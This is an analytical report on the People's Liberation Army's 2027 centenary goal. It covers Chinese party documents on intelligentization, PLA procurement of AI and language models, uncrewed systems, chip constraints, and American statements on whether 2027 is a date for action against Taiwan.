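# China's 2027 military centenary goal: artificial intelligence, Taiwan and assessments of progress

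## What the Chinese documents say the 2027 goal is

The 2027 goal is a target the Chinese Communist Party has set for its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), to meet by the army's centenary on 1 August 2027. Chinese texts on the goal deal mostly with military modernization, including the use of artificial intelligence across the force. They seldom openly link 2027 to an attack on Taiwan, though abroad the year is best known as a possible date for one.

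The PLA answers to the party and takes its orders from the Central Military Commission (CMC), a party body that Xi Jinping chairs. The party sets policy at plenums, the full meetings of its Central Committee. Every five years a plenum approves a proposal for the next five-year plan, and the National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopts a longer outline of that plan the following March. The 2027 goal has been through this process twice, for the 14th plan (2021–2025) and the 15th (2026–2030).

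### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

Three terms recur throughout. *Mechanization* means equipping forces with modern vehicles, ships, aircraft and weapons, such as replacing an infantry company's trucks with armoured fighting vehicles. *Informatization* means linking forces through digital sensors, networks and command systems, as when a carrier-based radar plane sends its radar data to the ships below. *Intelligentization* means building AI and related technologies into weapons, command, intelligence and logistics. *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, an issue of the Chinese policy newsletter Pekingnology, includes an example from the army newspaper *PLA Daily* in which the control system of a drone, boat or ground vehicle advances in stages from direct human operation, through modes in which a person only assists or authorizes, to full autonomy.

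Xu Qiliang, then a vice chairman of the CMC, said in November 2020 that mechanization is the base, informatization leads, and intelligentization gives the direction. The party wants "integrated development", which means working on all three at once instead of finishing one before starting the next. *PLA Daily* argued that real wars already mixed different levels of technology, as in Syria, where pickup trucks and homemade rockets shared the battlefield with stealth aircraft and cruise missiles. It also expressed hope that AI would help with problems that mechanization and informatization had created, such as machines too complex to control and more data than anyone could sort.

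### From the 2020 plenum to the 2026 plan

The Fifth Plenum of the 19th Central Committee closed on 29 October 2020 with a communique that tied army-building to 2027 for the first time. The fuller text, the proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan, came out on 3 November. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translated it as *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party*. In the first sentence of the defence section, the Central Committee calls for the party's absolute leadership over the army, faster integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization, more training, and a greater capacity to defend China's sovereignty, security and development interests. The sentence ends with "the centennial objective of building a [modernized] military by 2027".

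The translator added the bracketed word "modernized", which has no equivalent in the Chinese phrase, 建军百年奋斗目标. The first two characters, *jianjun*, can mean building an army or founding one, and they also appear in the Chinese name for Army Day, 1 August. If *jianjun* means founding here, the phrase is simply "the goal for the army's hundredth year", which gives a date but almost no detail about the goal itself.

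*China's 2027 Goal Marks the PLA's Centennial, Not an Expedited Military Modernization* (Hart, Glaser and Funaiole, 2021) reports that the 14th Five-Year Plan of March 2021 took its language directly from the proposal. On 30 July 2021, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, that the goal was the "most crucial of the three steps" of military modernization, according to the official English text, *Meet the Centenary Goal of the Armed Forces* (Xi, 2023). He said the armed forces' development plan for 2021–2025 set the tasks for achieving it. He also said that civilian departments and local governments should strengthen the defence functions of major infrastructure and help find jobs for soldiers' spouses.

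The wording has changed little since then. In his report to the Party Congress in October 2022, published in English in China Daily's *Party maps out path to progress*, Xi restated the goal and promised to "continue" integrated development. The Central Committee adopted its proposal for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which CSET has also translated, on 23 October 2025, and the legislature approved the outline in March 2026. The Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, found in *Decoding China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that much of the outline copies the proposal word for word.

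The title of the outline's defence part includes the centenary goal. EUCLERA's English version, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, again uses the verb "accelerate" for integrated development. The outline also calls for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces, means to counter such forces, and an "intelligent military system". In *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*, the defence analyst K. Tristan Tang compares this chapter with those of the two previous plans. Tang counts the intelligent military system, the development of data resources and a separate subsection on military governance among the new items, but finds that much of the rest is repeated. Tang takes the repetition as a sign that past reforms fell short. That may be right, but Tang concedes that five-year plans always include objectives that are not fully met in five years.

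On 30 July 2026, a year before the deadline, Xi told the Politburo to meet the goal on schedule and to "gradually" (逐步) build an intelligentized military system. *八一建军节前夕这次集体学习，传递了哪些重要信息？* (2026), a commentary on the session by the state broadcaster, CCTV News, reports both instructions. The word "gradually" suggests that the system is not due by the 2027 deadline.

The goal first appears in the public record in October 2020, but it may be older. *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), the Pentagon's annual report to Congress, traces it to an expanded meeting of the CMC in late 2019. Beijing has not published that decision, so the claim needs some caution. If the claim is right, it weakens the explanation that China set the goal in response to the events of 2020. Soon after the plenum, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, listed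 pressures that might lead people to expect a rushed timetable, all of which arose after late 2019: criticism of China over Covid-19, a border clash with India, and new American arms sales to Taiwan.

### Ren Guoqiang's four elements

The nearest thing to an official explanation came from Ren Guoqiang, spokesman of the Ministry of National Defense, on 26 November 2020. As Hart and colleagues relate it, he named four elements:

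1. Accelerate the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization.
2. Accelerate the modernization of military doctrine, organization, personnel, and weapons and equipment.
3. Put quality first and give priority to efficiency, so that money and effort yield more.
4. Raise defence strength and economic strength together. Military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian companies, universities and technology into military development, belongs here.

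None of these goals defines a point of completion, since an army can accelerate for decades and can always be more efficient. The party does set completion targets when it wants them. Xi's 2017 timetable called for the PLA to achieve mechanization by 2020, but only to make major progress on informatization. In 2020 the Central Committee called for faster integration of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization. On 1 August 2026, Xinhua's *PLA celebrates 99th founding anniversary in march toward world-class military* (2026) still described the army as "accelerating" that integration. The party never publicly scheduled the completion of intelligentization for 2027.

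### Did 2027 replace 2035?

Many early readers mistook the 2027 goal for a deadline to complete China's military modernization or match the United States. The South China Morning Post's *China vows to build 'fully modern army' by 2027* reported the view of Song Zhongping, a Hong Kong military analyst, that the PLA could be "on par with the US army". The *Hindustan Times* reported that China had finalized a plan to reach parity with the United States by 2027, and *Politico* wrote of an accelerated timeline. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who knows China well, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that Beijing now intended to complete its modernization programme by 2027. The Lowy Institute noticed the same misreading in the English edition of the *Global Times*, a Chinese party newspaper.

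Hart and colleagues, then at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, answered these claims in March 2021. They pointed out that the 14th plan kept basic modernization as a goal for 2035. They also cited Xi, who had just told military delegates to the legislature that a new three-step arrangement started in 2021, and Senior Colonel Li Haitao of China's National Defense University, who gave the steps as 2027, 2035 and mid-century. The third numbered item of the November 2020 proposal had already included "basically achieved" modernization of the armed forces among the aims for 2035. The Central Committee is unlikely to have set the same goal for both 2027 and 2035 in one document. A party resolution of November 2021, in the English text from China Daily (2021), lists all three dates.

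The history in Hart and colleagues also explains why the party needed a new date. Chinese leaders have planned military modernization in three steps since 1997, and by late 2020 the deadline for the first step of Xi's version was about to pass.

| Version | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang Zemin, 1997 | By 2010: a smaller, better organized force with high-technology equipment | By 2020: higher quality through rising budgets | By mid-century: modernization achieved |
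| Xi Jinping, 2017 | By 2020: mechanization achieved, major progress in informatization | By 2035: modernization basically complete | By mid-century: a "world-class" force |
| Since October 2020 | By 2027: the centenary goal | By 2035: unchanged | By mid-century: unchanged |

In 2017, Xi shortened the timetable by moving the target for basic modernization from mid-century to 2035. The 2020 change added a milestone where there had been none, without shortening the timetable further. The claim that the 2027 goal is parity with the United States came from commentators and newspapers, and nothing like it appears in the published party texts.

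M. Taylor Fravel, a scholar of Chinese strategy at MIT, held that the PLA had not accelerated its modernization, but an Indian analyst called this "debatable" in CCAS's *CMC Vice Chairman General Xu Qiliang Publishes Article in People's Daily*. The analyst went too far in adding that the 2022 Party Congress had told the PLA to complete modernization by 2027, since Xi's report mentions only the centenary goals for that year. Hart and colleagues showed that the deadlines had not changed, but the phrase "Not an Expedited Military Modernization" in their article's title is a broader claim. The PLA could speed up its work without changing its deadlines, and the party repeatedly uses the verb "accelerate".

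They may also have made too much of the symbolism by calling the goal a short-term marker and a powerful propaganda tool. It surely is useful as propaganda, but four months later Xi was talking about specific tasks in a military plan. The U.S. Department of Defense did not treat the goal as mainly symbolic either. In its 2021 report, it understood the goal broadly as networking the PLA's capabilities into one system for "intelligentized" warfare.

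### How corruption entered the goal

The 2020 text covered party control of the army but not corruption. The defence chapter of the 14th plan never mentions corruption, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The Three Pillars Underpinning the 2027 Centennial Military Building Goal*, a study of Chinese writing on the centenary goal. Before 2022, Chinese authors mostly treated anti-corruption work in the PLA as a way to restore the party's authority. Xi tied it to the centenary goal in his report to the Party Congress of October 2022. By the second half of 2023, writers were describing corruption as a structural threat to modernization and combat performance, and in January 2024 *PLA Daily* presented the anti-corruption campaign as essential to reaching the goal.

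The 2026 documents take this further. The outline of the 15th plan has provisions on supervising major military projects and on stricter discipline in "key sectors and fields". At the July 2026 session Xi asked for tighter oversight of major projects, to secure their quality and capability and keep them free of corruption. In the same week the state-media article *向着建军一百年奋斗目标阔步前行* (梅, 金 and 费, 2026) credited political "rectification" in the ranks with giving the goal a firmer ideological foundation. The removals also continue. *PLA Watch #27* (Morris, M’Ba and Ho, 2026) reports that 16 senior officers were formally expelled at a plenum in October 2026.

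The emphasis on loyalty and clean conduct is partly practical. Bribery in procurement can leave an army with weapons that do not work, so a leader who wants a capable force by a certain date has reason to care about it. But the party itself decides whether the army is loyal and clean, and outsiders cannot check its judgment. This theme was missing in 2020 but had become a condition of success by 2024, so the public meaning of the goal is somewhat flexible.

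### The missing yardstick

CSET noted in its introduction to the 2020 proposal that such documents contain no quantitative measures and leave the specifics to later plans. The later plans that Beijing has published do not give those specifics for the PLA. The 2026 outline includes many figures on civilian matters, such as forest cover and the concentration of fine particles in city air, but none in its part on the armed forces.

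The detailed requirements are presumably in the military development plan that Xi mentioned in 2021. The U.S. Department of Defense writes that Beijing has not revealed significant requirements of the goal, and it tries to infer them from PLA writings on three "strategic capabilities". The official texts give the dates and priorities and show how both have shifted, but they do not state what level of capability the CMC would accept as success.

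The PLA had an earlier deadline of this kind, to complete mechanization by the end of 2020. The defence white paper of July 2019 still described mechanization as incomplete. On 8 November 2020 Wu Zhizhong, a researcher at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, wrote that the army's mechanization and informatization were "not sufficient" and that its intelligentization had only just begun. Eighteen days later, according to Pekingnology, the defence ministry announced that the PLA had basically accomplished mechanization. A similar announcement is likely in August 2027, shortly before the next Party Congress, and it will be weak evidence of the PLA's capabilities.

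## Artificial intelligence in the goal: doctrine, purchases and fielded systems

Party leaders have told the PLA to adopt AI faster, but their plans and speeches barely describe what the AI is for. How the PLA expects to fight is a better guide. Since 2021 its writers have discussed a "core operational concept" called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which aims to find and strike weak points in an opponent's military system, above all that of the United States, instead of wearing down the whole force.

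A related theory, system destruction warfare, explains why this might work. A modern force depends on its sensors, communications and command posts, so an attacker can paralyse it by hitting a few critical ones. An attacker might stop a carrier group, for example, by cutting the links that carry targeting data to its ships. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the new concept probably connects the CMC's secret strategic guidelines, which are too general to carry out directly, with the joint operations doctrine that the PLA issued in November 2020.

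### Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, step by step

In outline, sensors collect data, software fuses it, commanders choose among options, forces strike, and someone checks the result. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) studied PLA requests to companies, which show where in this sequence military units hoped to use AI.

Chinese military units asked for AI that would sharpen weak sensor returns, spot camouflaged soldiers and pick out submarines from sonar recordings. They also wanted models of ocean noise, salinity and temperature, which affect how well sonar works. American submarines are harder to detect than Chinese ones and could matter a great deal in a war over Taiwan, which probably explains the interest.

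A single sensor often cannot identify an object. A radar satellite can find a ship through cloud without identifying it, while a drone's camera can identify the ship but needs a clear view. Fusion software matches the two reports and combines them into a single track of the ship. The PLA asked for fusion of optical, infrared, radio and other data, including data from foreign-owned satellites. Probasco and colleagues call this kind of fusion technically difficult because the data comes from many kinds of platform.

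To give commanders options, the PLA is looking for decision-support software that forecasts events, allocates resources and helps set military objectives. The U.S. Department of Defense describes a similar role for wargames, in which staff officers show the likely results of several courses of action and the commander adjusts the plan. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for weaknesses in its officer corps. This is risky because an officer who struggles to judge a plan may also struggle to judge the software's advice.

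For strikes, the PLA wanted fast links between the platforms that detect a target and those that fire on it. In one request, it asked for a system to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In others, it asked for AI inside weapons, to help missiles distinguish targets from background clutter or help torpedoes home in on theirs.

Damage assessment is the last step in targeting. Without it, a force may waste missiles on targets it has already destroyed or stop attacking a radar that still works. The PLA asked for an airborne assessment platform and for algorithms that measure structural damage in drone images. It made few such requests, and most of its targeting requests were for finding, locating and tracking targets.

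Some of the requests have little to do with this sequence. One was for a deepfake system that would draw on material in at least ten languages and replace people's faces in video. Another was for a tool to search phones for banned images and for payments that suggested gambling. The tool may have been meant for the phones of the PLA's own personnel, which would fit the party's concern with discipline in the ranks.

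In its 2025 report, the U.S. Department of Defense found that the PLA was still developing the theory, doctrine and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare, and was trying out different AI capabilities throughout 2024. The PLA also revises doctrine slowly. It issued its current generation of doctrine in 2020, 21 years after the previous one, and its leaders have complained that they cannot make rolling updates. This pace suits AI poorly, because a leading model can be out of date within months.

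### What the PLA has tried to buy

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, who work at CSET like Probasco and colleagues, studied contract award notices in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025). Together the two studies give the broadest public view of the PLA's AI purchases.

| | Probasco and colleagues | McFaul and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | More than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals | 2,857 AI-related award notices |
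| Period | January 2023 to December 2024 | January 2023 to December 2024 |
| Method | Keyword searches and language models to find and translate requests; researchers read a large subset | Keyword searches and language models to find notices and extract winners and prices; researchers checked a subset |
| Bidders and winners | No count | 3,789 bidders, 1,560 winners |
| Size | Mostly small budgets, often with three to six months to deliver | $535.5 million in the 2,090 notices that give a price |
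| Gaps | No classified documents; no count by task or type of AI | No classified documents; some notices missing for January to April 2023 |

The two totals cannot be used to calculate a success rate, because the PLA does not publish every award. "AI-related" is a broad label that includes virtual reality, data storage and smart manufacturing. Probasco and colleagues did not cite individual requests, which are no longer online, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation.

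The contracts are small, with an average price of about $256,000 in the award notices. Their total is a tiny fraction of China's military spending, which is several hundred billion dollars a year. Probasco and colleagues found no requests for major weapons and think many of the purchases were trials or prototypes. The number of award notices grew from 1,039 in May–December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

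McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts. Of these, 243 were companies that do not report state ownership. They won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But state-owned firms received about 63 percent of the disclosed money. Their contracts averaged $747,340, compared with $170,048 for the other companies. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts. Among companies that do not report state ownership, iFlytek Digital won the most, with 20, including one for speech processing and translation.

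This is military-civil fusion in practice, though the policy may not have caused it. An earlier CSET study identified 273 suppliers of AI equipment to the PLA, most of them private technology companies founded after 2010. Private suppliers are therefore not new, and the later figures suggest that the larger contracts still tend to go to the old defence firms. Some of the "private" companies may also have undisclosed state ties.

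### DeepSeek and other language models

Most of the documents in the two CSET studies predate January 2025, when the Chinese AI company DeepSeek became famous. PLA buyers quickly took up its models. Reuters reviewed hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records for an investigation that TechCentral published as *How Beijing’s army of robot dogs and AI drones could redefine warfare* (2025). According to the version in BusinessWorld, Reuters found a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Alibaba's Qwen model, but could not verify all of its material.

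Other researchers have found the same pattern. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* cites PLA experts who describe DeepSeek as an evolving architecture that they hope to use throughout command, communications and intelligence. In April 2026, CSET researchers wrote in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* that they had seen PLA requests to deploy models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, and concluded that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models. The security company Recorded Future was more cautious, judging in 2025 that the PLA had "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work.

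Routine uses seem the most plausible so far. A language model can translate intercepted messages, summarize reports, write code for cyber operations or tailor propaganda to an audience, all without choosing a target. A tender that mentions DeepSeek may be for an office assistant, so the number of such tenders is weak evidence of how far AI is used in combat command.

### Uncrewed systems on parade and in use

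On 3 September 2025 the PLA paraded uncrewed systems through Beijing in separate formations. They included drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters, ground vehicles, four-legged "robot wolves", surface boats and very large underwater vehicles. The parade shows that Chinese industry can build the airframes and hulls, but seeing a vehicle carried on a truck reveals almost nothing about its software or how many the PLA has.

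The same caution applies to company displays. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled the P60, a vehicle that can carry out combat-support tasks autonomously at 50 km/h. Norinco said it was powered by DeepSeek. DeepSeek had become widely known only a few weeks earlier, so Norinco may have added the model to a largely finished vehicle.

Exercises are somewhat better evidence because soldiers have to operate the equipment, although the PLA scripts its drills and chooses which images to release. State media have shown armed robot dogs made by Unitree, a Chinese robotics company, in military drills, and the U.S. Department of Defense reports that uncrewed systems increasingly appear in PLA exercises and training.

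The PLA also uses drones on real missions, and can run long patrols with them in peacetime. Japan's defence ministry has repeatedly reported Chinese reconnaissance drones flying between Taiwan and Yonaguni, the nearest Japanese island. It is unclear how much AI these flights involve, since people on the ground can steer the aircraft and study the images. Closer coordination between crewed and uncrewed aircraft may take longer. Two Chinese companies flew prototypes of sixth-generation aircraft in December 2024, and the U.S. Department of Defense expects such aircraft, which could guide drones in combat, to be operational by 2035.

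### Networks, data, models and chips

Fusion depends on networks that carry data between services with different equipment and message formats. From 2016 to 2024 the Strategic Support Force handled space, cyber and much of the PLA's information work. The CMC dissolved it in April 2024 and created the Information Support Force, which is responsible for the PLA's networks. This force, the Cyberspace Force and the Aerospace Force now answer directly to the CMC. The change fits a concept built on centralized command, though dissolving the Strategic Support Force after only eight years also suggests the CMC was unhappy with it.

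The Pentagon's account of the other inputs describes the situation in 2024, and more recent sources update it. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026. Chapter 7 covers China's use of data for economic and military ends, and chapter 8 covers its effort to control AI technology from chips to models. *The People's Republic of Data* (2026), an earlier USCC brief, traces the data policy to 2020, when China designated data a factor of production, alongside inputs such as labour and capital. The brief lists better intelligence collection and military capabilities among Beijing's aims.

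Models have improved more clearly than the other inputs. The Pentagon saw the gap with American models narrowing in 2024. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the USCC, found that by March 2026 Chinese laboratories were working close to the frontier despite limited computing power. Most of them publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also describes Chinese performance as near the frontier, but attributes much of the apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models.

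Chips are a harder problem. The USCC's annual report found that Chinese AI processors still lag behind their American rivals and that the PLA still seeks Nvidia's, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). A fuller account by the Taiwanese news site Newtalk lists weaknesses in chip manufacturing, memory, production equipment and software, and says the commission described the shortfall in computing power as "quite large". PLA-linked bodies tried to obtain Nvidia's A100, H100, H800 and H200 chips between 2019 and 2025 for uses including cybersecurity and nuclear simulation. Some succeeded, including Northwestern Polytechnical University, a defence university under American sanctions, which bought H200s and rented computing power. Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips remotely through data centres in countries such as Malaysia, a loophole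 that Washington moved to close in the week of the report.

Chinese companies are working around the shortage. *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) describes five models trained on domestic chips. *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, achieved a 55-fold gain in efficiency by redesigning the system. It also reports that in December 2026 the company's founder still called limited computing power the biggest constraint on its new M4 model, and gave the model 50 out of 100. The article appeared in the *Global Times*, a party-run newspaper with little reason to exaggerate the shortage.

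The chip shortage probably hurts the PLA less than it hurts AI companies. Training a leading model takes far more computing than running it, and a military unit can download a model that a company trained on American chips and run it on Chinese hardware. The shortage matters more when the PLA has to train its own models on secret data or run large simulations, uses that commercial models cannot easily cover.

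### Doubts inside the PLA

CSET reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare and found that Chinese defence experts worried about technical obstacles, including data, testing and trust.

The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own to train software on. It is trying to make up for this with simulations, lessons from Ukraine, and professional "blue forces", units that imitate American equipment and tactics in training. Data from training against these units is useful, but its accuracy is limited by how well the PLA understands American forces.

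Some procurement money is going to testing. A subsidiary of the missile maker China Aerospace Science and Technology won a contract to develop measures of how well sensors perform on its Rainbow-4 drone. Another procurement request included three benchmark datasets for detecting deepfakes. These are sensible steps, but they cover narrow tasks and do not test the whole chain from sensor to strike.

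Some powerful PLA institutions support using DeepSeek while others doubt that it can be trusted, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The doubts are reasonable, since a language model can give a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. One response is to keep people involved in decisions. In January 2024 Northwestern Polytechnical University won a small contract, worth about $167,000, for a decision system that combines human and machine control.

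The PLA's own networks have weaknesses too. In its earlier study, CSET suggested that the PLA might compensate by putting AI onboard drones and vehicles, so that they can keep working when their link fails. PLA units have since asked for networks that can link swarms of drones and for algorithms to resist jamming. Autonomous drones and vehicles raise a political problem, because the party cannot supervise them once they lose contact with headquarters.

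That difficulty is greater in the PLA than in most armies. A political commissar shares authority with the commander, and party committees make important decisions collectively, which is slow compared with software that proposes a strike in seconds. But leaders who distrust their officers may welcome tools that let headquarters see and direct more. The CSET researchers regard over-automation as an escalation risk, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves open how much the PLA will delegate in a conventional war.

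### Between a tender and a battlefield

A tender shows what a unit wanted on a certain date. Before the PLA can field it, a company has to deliver a product that works, and the PLA has to buy it in quantity, train people to use it and connect it to its other systems. In November 2024 the PLA issued a tender for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters could not establish whether anyone supplied them. Public tenders can also understate what the PLA has, since secrecy may keep its best systems out of them.

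Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the US intelligence agencies' 2026 Annual Threat Assessment said AI had influenced targeting in recent conflicts. The PLA has not tested its own AI in combat, so even systems that pass their trials have not faced an enemy trying to defeat them. Sonar software, for example, may correctly sort every recording in the PLA's archive and still miss an American submarine running more quietly than any in the archive, or follow a decoy built to sound like a submarine.

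## Statements and intelligence on whether 2027 is a date for Taiwan

PLA doctrine and purchases point to a force preparing for a possible war with the United States, most likely over Taiwan, but they give no date for one. The date comes mainly from American officials, and public discussion of their statements often runs together three claims:

- **Ability:** the PLA should be able to take Taiwan by 2027.
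- **Order:** Xi Jinping has ordered the PLA to be ready by then.
- **Plan:** China intends to attack in 2027.

The Pentagon's annual reports support the claim about ability, and an article by a Chinese general supports it less directly. The claim about an order rests on secret intelligence that William Burns, then director of the CIA, described in 2023. The claim about a plan has the least evidence, and the US intelligence agencies rejected it in March 2026.

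### Davidson's "next six years"

Admiral Philip Davidson, then commander of US forces in the Indo-Pacific, testified to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 9 March 2021. Senator Dan Sullivan listed Chinese actions over the previous year that alarmed him, including a border conflict with India, a trade embargo against Australia and the suppression of dissent in Hong Kong, and asked how they affected Davidson's timeline for a conflict in the Taiwan Strait. Davidson pointed to the ships, aircraft and rockets China had fielded, and said he worried that it was bringing forward its ambition to supplant the United States by 2050. He said that Taiwan was one of China's ambitions before then, and that the threat was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years".

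A "threat" could mean that China would be able to attack or that it would want to. Davidson did not mention 2027, the PLA's centenary or an order from Xi in his answer. Counted strictly, his six years end in March 2027, almost five months before the centenary. The two dates were close enough for people to merge them, and the period to 2027 became known as the Davidson window.

Later accounts attribute to Davidson two statements that are not in his answer to Sullivan. Yang's CNN report, *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*, says he stated that China wanted to be ready to invade within six years. The Washington Times (2026) reports that he disclosed an order to the PLA to prepare.

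Beijing accused Davidson of trying to "hype up" the threat to inflate American defence spending, according to the Taipei Times (2021). Minutes before Davidson's warning, Sullivan had asked whether he needed full funding for the Pacific Deterrence Initiative, a $4.6 billion programme to strengthen US forces in the region, and he had said yes. A commander seeking funding has a reason to stress urgency, though that doesn't make him wrong. Admiral John Aquilino, who was about to succeed Davidson, offered no timeline at his confirmation hearing two weeks later. He told senators, "You have to ask him where he made that assessment", UPI (2021) reported.

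### Burns and the reported order

Burns was more specific at Georgetown University on 2 February 2023, when he said the United States knew "as a matter of intelligence" that Xi had ordered the PLA to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Radio Free Asia's *CIA director* (2023) also reports that he then said Xi had not necessarily decided to invade in 2027 or any other year.

Burns repeated both points in a television interview on 26 February, published as CBS News' *Transcript* (2023). He added that Xi and his commanders doubted whether they could invade successfully, and that Russia's experience in Ukraine had probably reinforced those doubts. He thought the risk of force would grow later in the decade and into the next one. Burns was therefore asserting that there was an order, but not that there was a plan. Some later accounts omit this qualification. The Washington Times reports him as saying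 in 2023 that an assault was a matter of when, not if, although he said on CBS that a military conflict was not inevitable.

The evidence for the order is hard to judge because the intelligence remains secret. It could be a document, an intercepted conversation or one agent's account. When the CBS interviewer asked how well the CIA could see into Xi's decision-making, Burns called this the hardest question for any intelligence service. Asked whether the agency knew Xi's circle as well as it had known Vladimir Putin's, he said only that it was working very hard on it. Still, an order to an army should be easier to detect than a leader's private intentions, because many officers have to know about it to carry it out.

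It is also unclear whether this order is one of the centenary goal's unpublished requirements or Xi gave it separately. If it is part of the goal, a Chinese official could truthfully describe the goal as military modernization while leaving out what the PLA is modernizing for.

### How the Pentagon's wording hardened

The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China* (2021) said that if the PLA met its 2027 goals, they "could provide Beijing with more credible military options in a Taiwan contingency". The Pentagon (2022) wrote that the goal could make the PLA "a more credible military tool" for the party as it pursued unification. A US official declined to name a date when China might use force, and Defense One (2022) noted that the Pentagon had neither endorsed nor dismissed 2027. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the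 People’s Republic of China* (2023) kept the "more credible military tool" phrase.

The Jamestown Foundation found that the Chinese military sources behind the Pentagon's reports, including the December 2024 edition, did not explicitly connect the 2027 goal to a war over Taiwan. The sources suggested that a modernized PLA could compel Taiwan's leaders to negotiate.

In the executive summary of the 2025 edition, the U.S. Department of Defense writes more bluntly that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027. The sentence no longer includes the words "if realized" and "could", and it now describes China's own expectation. Beyond the Horizon, a think tank that compared the reports from 2020 to 2025, found that China's aims had stayed the same while American concern grew that its military options were becoming usable sooner. The 2025 sentence still concerns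 China's ability to win a war, not whether its leaders have decided to fight one.

This bluntness comes partly from how the Pentagon condensed its own analysis. The fuller discussion, on page 10, covers three "strategic capabilities" that the PLA has linked to the 2027 goal. The Pentagon uses the PLA's names for them, but its explanations are largely inference, which it signals with "likely" and "probably".

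| PLA term | What the Pentagon infers |
|---|---|
| Strategic decisive victory (战略决胜) | This "likely" requires a credible ability to win a conflict at acceptable cost. The PLA "probably" measures it against a Taiwan war with US involvement, the hardest case it plans for. |
| Strategic counterbalance (战略制衡) | This "likely" requires enough strategic deterrence, including nuclear weapons, to deter or restrain US involvement. |
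| Strategic deterrence and control (战略慑控) | This "likely" requires enough force to keep a war from spreading and to dissuade other countries from taking advantage of it. |

On this reading, the PLA would have to defeat Taiwan and any American forces that came to help, while its nuclear weapons gave the United States a reason to stay out or limit its involvement. It would also need forces to spare, for instance to deter India from pressing its border claims during the war. The interpretation is plausible, since Taiwan is the hardest case against which the PLA could test itself, but none of the three Chinese terms mentions Taiwan. In the executive summary, the Pentagon drops the words "likely" and "probably" and writes that the PLA "must be able to achieve" decisive victory over Taiwan, so someone who reads only the summary could easily mistake the Pentagon's deduction for a Chinese requirement.

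### What Beijing has said

Official Chinese texts rarely connect the goal with Taiwan. The clearest exception the Jamestown Foundation found is a 2023 article in the journal *Military Science* by Lieutenant General He Lei, a vice president of the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences. He Lei lists four missions for the armed forces: defending sovereignty and territory, achieving national unification, protecting overseas interests, and maintaining regional and global peace. He argues that the PLA must reach the 2027 goal on schedule to be capable of these missions. He also writes that "Taiwan independence" forces, with American and Western backing, are damaging the prospects for peaceful unification.

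The article is good evidence that a senior PLA officer saw Taiwan as one purpose of the goal. It does not support the idea of an attack in 2027, because He Lei never calls the year a deadline for military action. The Jamestown Foundation regards the article as a notable shift in Chinese public discourse, which is a large claim to base on one semi-official text. The PLA has long described Taiwan as its "primary strategic direction", so it would be odd if a major modernization goal had nothing to do with the island. Other Chinese academics and officials who discuss a timetable for Taiwan often have dates far later than 2027 in mind.

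Western writers have nonetheless suggested reasons why Xi might want the ability by 2027. Chinese strategists may think their military position will be strongest in the second half of this decade, before new American weapons and stronger alliances change the balance. Xi may also want progress on unification to bolster his legitimacy, and he has said the dispute cannot be passed from generation to generation. These motives would help explain an order to be ready, but they are not evidence that he gave one.

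Xi reportedly addressed the question when he met President Biden near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. According to a senior US official quoted by The Washington Times (2023), Xi said he had heard the American reports about military action in 2027 or 2035. "There are no such plans," he said, with slight exasperation, and added that no one had talked to him about this. In an account NBC News published the following month, citing current and former US officials, Xi told Biden that China would reunify with Taiwan, but that American predictions of 2025 or 2027 were wrong because he had not set a time frame.

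Both versions come from the American side, and in both Xi denies a plan to attack but does not clearly deny an order to be ready. The remark that no one had talked to him about it is strange because Xi, as chairman of the CMC, would be the one giving such an order. His denial is weak evidence of his intentions, since a leader preparing a surprise attack would say the same. President Trump claimed in August 2025 that Xi had promised never to invade while Trump was in office, but Beijing has not confirmed this.

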